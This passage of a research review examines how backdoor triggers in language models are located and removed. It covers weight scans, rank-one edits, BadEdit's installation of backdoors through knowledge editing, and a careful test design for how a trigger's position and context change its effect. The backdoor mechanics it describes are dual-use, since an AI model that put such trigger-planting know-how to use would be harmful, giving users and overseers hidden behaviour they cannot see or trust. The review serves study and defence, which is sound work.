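Finding the trigger word doesn't show where the model recognises it. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left attack success at 97%. The scan covers only even-numbered layers, so the unscanned layers may have been enough to keep the backdoor working. The study's cumulative restoration required 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models.

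A rank-one edit that made the first six layers ignore the recovered token worked much better, cutting average attack success from 100% to 14% across 17 models. In a separate comparison, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well. Both methods probably work by hiding the token from the rest of the model, which would be effective wherever the model recognises the trigger.

### How this compares with a knowledge edit

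Knowledge edits and backdoors can both create a signal at one particular token early in the model. MEMIT edits GPT-J at a similar depth to where the Gaperon triggers form. After an edit, attention must still carry the new object to the end of the prompt, whereas the Gaperon trigger was already at the end.

Knowledge edits and triggers can involve quite different parts of a model. ROME's change is in one MLP because the editor chose to put it there. In Gaperon, many attention heads assemble the trigger, and the last MLP is mainly responsible for producing French. Some of this difference must come from the tasks, since recalling a city isn't the same as changing language. Finding a trigger's signal at a certain layer therefore doesn't mean that a rank-one edit there would remove it, or that a fact edit would work best there.

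Li, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *BadEdit* that a locate-then-edit method, a type of knowledge editing, can install a backdoor. They argue that a single key is not enough, because a trigger can appear in text about anything and its vector changes too much between contexts, so they use several keys taken from different texts. ROME deals with the same problem by averaging one key over random prefixes.

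The weight scan depends on context in a similar way. It averages each token's vector over five short sentence openings. In tests on 12 models, some trained to resist the scan, this averaging found the right word in all 12, while using the token alone found it in only 8.

### Does any of this explain the effects of position?

Knowing where a model recognises a trigger explains only a little of the trigger's dependence on position and context. It helps most with word order. The Gaperon work offers a plausible reason why the trigger tolerates rearranged words, but not why it works poorly when their order is fully reversed.

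The patching studies show where the signal is when the trigger comes at the end of the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues varied the length of the passage before the trigger, which changed its absolute position, but they averaged over these lengths instead of comparing them. The output always began straight after the trigger, as the French or German does in the example training texts they print. The models may never have had to learn to carry the signal across other text, and nobody has tested whether they can.

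The Gaperon circuit also doesn't explain why a trigger would work poorly at the end of a prompt, as VPI did in the tests by Li and colleagues. The weight scan was developed on models with triggers at either end. Three of them had the trigger as a suffix, and the scan found it in all three, but the study doesn't report how well those triggers worked when moved elsewhere in the prompt.

The closest work to a mechanism for position is Wen and colleagues' study of a length-based backdoor. They estimated how much each input token contributed to the prediction. With an ordinary trigger word at the start, the contribution was concentrated on that word, whereas with the length trigger it was spread over the tokens around and after the point where the input became long enough. They treat these estimates as only suggestive, and base their conclusion about relative position on separate experiments that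 changed the position signal itself. Those experiments explain how position can act as a trigger, but not why a fixed phrase works better in one place than another.

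## How should position and context dependence be tested?

A good test changes one feature of the prompt at a time, runs the same prompts on an unmodified model, and checks that the key words reached the model.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a prompt has $a$ tokens before the key phrase, $k$ tokens in the phrase and $b$ tokens after it. Its length is

$$N = a + k + b.$$

If $N$ stays fixed, moving the phrase later raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, so a change in success could come from either the phrase's absolute position or its distance to the end. Two series of prompts can separate these effects: one adds neutral text only before the phrase, which keeps its distance to the end fixed, and the other adds it only after, which keeps its absolute position fixed. Both series make the prompt longer, and Wen and colleagues showed that length alone can act as a trigger, so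 the tester also needs prompts of each length without the phrase.

The two series also help find the cause of a failure. If an edit fails only when neutral text follows the subject, the causal mask rules out a change in the key, so the failure must come from a later step.

The other features are easier to vary:

- **Order:** Rearrange a trigger's words and keep everything else the same. A fact rarely allows exactly the same words in both orders, so use several templates that put the subject first and several that put the relation first.
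- **Surrounding text:** Compare a related sentence with a neutral one of the same length in tokens, and with the related sentence's own words in random order. If the shuffled words do as much harm as the sentence, its meaning probably isn't the cause.
- **Speaker:** Put the same sentence in the system message, the user's message or the model's reply, and keep the chat markers in all three.
- **Question form:** Ask for the same fact as an unfinished statement, a question and a multiple-choice item, after identical text.

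A single neutral passage may contain a word that happens to affect the answer, so each condition needs many passages.

### The unmodified model as a control

Added text can change a model's answers whether or not anyone has edited it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, gave Llama-3 8B multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and the new answer. They asked the questions alone and after passages about unrelated facts. These are the shares of questions on which the model chose the new answer, before editing and after 1,000 edits with each of two methods:

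| Model | Question alone | After irrelevant text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7% | 17.6% | −16.1 points |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 21.9% | −20.0 points |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 20.0% | −17.3 points |

Without the first row, irrelevant text would seem to cost RLEdit 20 points. But the unedited model lost 16.1 points too, so the effect on the edits themselves is the difference between the two changes:

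$$(21.9 - 41.9) - (17.6 - 33.7) = -3.9 \text{ points}.$$

For UltraEdit it is only −1.2 points. The subtraction is less useful when the unedited model almost never gives the new answer, because its score can then barely fall. In that case, facts the model already knows make a better comparison. If the same text also stops the model from recalling those facts, the edit isn't unusually fragile.

For a backdoor, the control is a copy of the model trained the same way but without trigger examples. A copy with an edit to an unrelated fact is also useful, because it reveals general damage from editing.

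### Probability, forced tokens and free generation

CounterFact's rule, the most lenient common score, only compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, point out that a model may assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one and still generate neither, because both are improbable.

Another common score uses teacher forcing. The tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks whether it predicts each token of that answer from the correct tokens before it. A model that gets only the first of four tokens wrong scores 75%, although an answer it generated itself would have started with the wrong token and might have stayed wrong.

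CounterFact can't show whether edits fail more often on longer answers, because about 98% of its new objects are a single token in Llama-3's vocabulary. Park and Jo built a test with longer answers for the diffusion model LLaDA. Edits succeeded for 59.5% of two-token answers and 26.5% of four-token answers. In one failure, the target was "trance" but the model wrote "dance", which has the same second token.

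In free generation, the model writes its own answer and decides when to stop. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how far results fall under these conditions. They collected 19,249 ordinary trivia questions and edited each model to correct its wrong answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. The main reason was the change in scoring and prompt format, rather than the new questions. Changing only the scoring and format lowered average success on CounterFact from 96.5% to 55.7% across three models.

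They then varied the test conditions separately on Llama-3 8B, using 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, share of tokens correct | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Add a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
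| Have GPT-4o mini judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change, which was to stop cutting each output to the length of the correct answer, lowered scores the most. The cutting had hidden whatever the model wrote next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, then kept repeating the name. It had recalled the fact but failed to stop. Other outputs went on to add false statements, and Ye and colleagues show a case in which the model gave the new answer, retracted it and returned to the old one. A tester should therefore record separately whether the first answer is right and whether the model later contradicts it.

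The gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores persists with newer methods, though its size varies. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) tested AlphaEdit after a long series of edits to Llama-3.1 8B. On the edited prompts, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with free generation. On reworded questions, it scored 49.7% and 51.4%, so teacher forcing doesn't always inflate a score. *KLOD* reports that its main comparisons between methods held in free generation.

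The choice of score can change how large the difference between methods looks. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit led RLEdit by 2.6 points with teacher forcing and by 25.5 points when another model judged the answers.

The main score should come from free generation, because it is closest to what a user sees. *CrispEdit* (2026), for example, tests each edit with the bare question and with an instruction to answer it, and lets the model write up to 40 tokens. Probabilities are also worth recording, because they can show an edit gradually weakening in prompts where the written answer hasn't yet changed.

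### When to combine changes

With six features and three versions of each, changing one at a time takes 13 conditions: a baseline and two alternatives for each feature. Testing every combination takes $3^6 = 729$. The shorter design is enough if each feature has the same effect whatever the others are, but this isn't always true. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the effect of a task instruction on ROME depended on where the output ended:

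| Prompt | Output cut to the answer's length | Model stops by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| With instruction | 78.3% | 55.6% |

The instruction lowered success by 17.1 points in one column and raised it by 7.8 points in the other, probably because it made the edit harder to retrieve but helped the model stop. Someone who tested only one column would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

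A reasonable plan is to run the 13 conditions first and then combine the features that are likely to interact. Position may interact with prompt length, and surrounding text may interact with the speaker, as it did in the CHED tests. Trigger tests always need to cover every combination of training position and test position.

### Did the words reach the model?

Chat software often changes a prompt before the model receives it. It may drop old messages, replace them with a summary or cut the text to a fixed length. If this removes the trigger, a normal response from the model provides no evidence about the backdoor.

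Suppose a trigger reaches the model in 60% of trials and works in 95% of those. The observed success rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57.$$

Of the 43 points of apparent failure, 40 are lost delivery and only 3 are the model's.

Position can also appear to matter because triggers in some positions are cut off before they reach the model. An informal experiment in 2026 placed harmless strings at different points in conversations and checked whether they remained in the final tokenized input. It ran 916,200 trials using the tokenizers of four small models and limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens. When the software kept only the end of a conversation that exceeded the limit, a string at the start survived in 21% of trials and one at the end in 94%. A model that responded to 95% of the triggers it received, regardless of position, would then appear to respond to 20% of triggers placed at the start and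 89% of those placed at the end.

The remedy is to save the final token sequence for every trial and check that it contains the whole trigger or, for an edit, the whole subject. This check is stricter than necessary where software summarises old messages, because a summary can keep a phrase's meaning without its exact words.

Both rates are worth reporting because the observed rate describes the whole system, while the rate among delivered prompts describes the model. But the delivered prompts may be shorter on average, so a fair comparison between positions uses prompts of the same length.

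### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Measurements inside the model can narrow down the cause of a failure. For a ROME edit, the tester can compare the retrieved fraction in a prompt that works with the fraction in one that fails. If they are about equal, the cause is probably in later layers. Internal methods can also mislead. The longest-running dispute about them is whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

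In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well a ROME edit works there. They measured both at several layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

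The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably came from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Success varied more when the researchers tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and other tasks such as erasing a fact, but tracing still never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

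Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing locates the fact's information during a normal run, but an edit has to be made somewhere it can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to.

*Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), also found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit, but found that another form of localisation helped. They looked for the layers where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the model's activations, then fine-tuned only the MLPs there. On multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, this beat the other ways of choosing weights by more than 40 points. Retraining on half of the original facts then brought back about 20% of the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. But when they changed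 the sport of every player in a sport at once, most ways of choosing weights worked about equally well. Localisation may therefore matter more for how well an edit holds up than for whether it works on the original prompt.

An experiment by Wang and Veitch casts doubt on using a successful edit to infer where a model represents something. They optimised changes to 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because they seemed to represent truthfulness. This made the model about as truthful as training it without restricting the changes to those heads. But optimising changes to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did optimising changes to one head alone for 5 of the 24 heads they picked at random.

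More recent results are mixed. Park and Jo compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict the 2023 finding, because averages over many facts can agree when the results for individual facts don't. In a model that handles images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a small advantage for layers chosen by tracing, but it compared them with the last three layers, which is an easier test than a fixed set of early or middle layers.

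Tracing results can depend on the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt expressed it. They tried only a few hand-picked prompts, but a layer found with one wording may not apply to another.

### When does an internal state explain a position effect?

A model can need an internal state to produce an answer even if that state doesn't explain why the answer changes with position. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time at the end of a prompt and 40% in the middle. If deleting the state vector at the trigger's last token reduces both rates to zero, the model needs that vector in both positions, but the result doesn't explain why the trigger works better at the end.

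A more direct test copies the vector from the prompt that works into the one that fails:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{middle}}}{P_{\text{end}} - P_{\text{middle}}}.$$

If success in the middle rises from 40% to 80%, the vector accounts for $40/50 = 80\%$ of the 50-point gap. If it rises only to 45%, the vector accounts for 10%, and most of the gap has another cause. Copying in the other direction should lower success at the end. Because any replacement can disturb the model, the tester should also copy the vector from another prompt with the trigger in the middle as a control.

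Even a share of 80% leaves some of the cause unknown, because the copied vector contains information about both its position and the text before it. Separating the two still requires the two series of prompts with added text.

### A test for one edited fact and one harmless trigger

Small samples need suitable confidence intervals. If a trigger works in 50 trials out of 50, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurdly certain. In simulations with few trials, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals remained reliable. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ over $n$ independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval is

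$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 50 out of 50, it runs from 92.9% to 100%. For 190 out of 200, it runs from 91.0% to 97.3%.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent trials. If $m$ answers to each prompt have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, $n$ answers are worth only

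$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 passages, ten answers to each and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between answers to the same passage, the 200 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), allowing for repeated answers can make standard errors more than three times as large. New passages are therefore a better use of computing time than more answers to the same ones.

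The test below uses 200 neutral passages, with one freely generated answer to each in every condition. Because the passages stay the same, the tester can compare conditions passage by passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this approach for comparing models because it reduces noise. The tester can calculate a confidence interval for a difference by resampling whole passages many times, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with whole questions. That paper also compares two samples from one model, where any difference must be noise.

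To claim that position has no effect, the tester should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Results for one fact or one trained model are weak evidence about others, so the tester should repeat the test with other facts and several separately trained copies of the backdoored model.

The edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the trigger is a phrase that switches the output from English to French. Every row should also include results from the unmodified control model, the number of prompts that reached the model intact, and a 95% interval for each success rate.

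| Feature | Edited fact | Harmless trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 neutral tokens, then "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | 200 neutral tokens, then the trigger |
| Absolute position | 0 or 800 neutral tokens before the statement | 0 or 800 neutral tokens before the trigger |
| Distance from the end | 200 or 800 neutral tokens between the tower's name and the question | 200 or 800 neutral tokens after the trigger |
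| Order | Templates with the city relation before the tower's name | The trigger's words in every other order |
| Surrounding text | A sentence about Paris, the same words shuffled, or a neutral sentence | A passage like those in training, the same words shuffled, or a different kind of text |
| Speaker | The sentence about Paris in the system message, user's message or model's reply | The trigger in the system message, user's message or model's reply |
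| Question form | Unfinished statement, direct question or multiple choice | Request to continue, answer or summarise a text |
| False activation | The same prompts about the Louvre, which should still give Paris | A lookalike phrase, which should leave the output in English |
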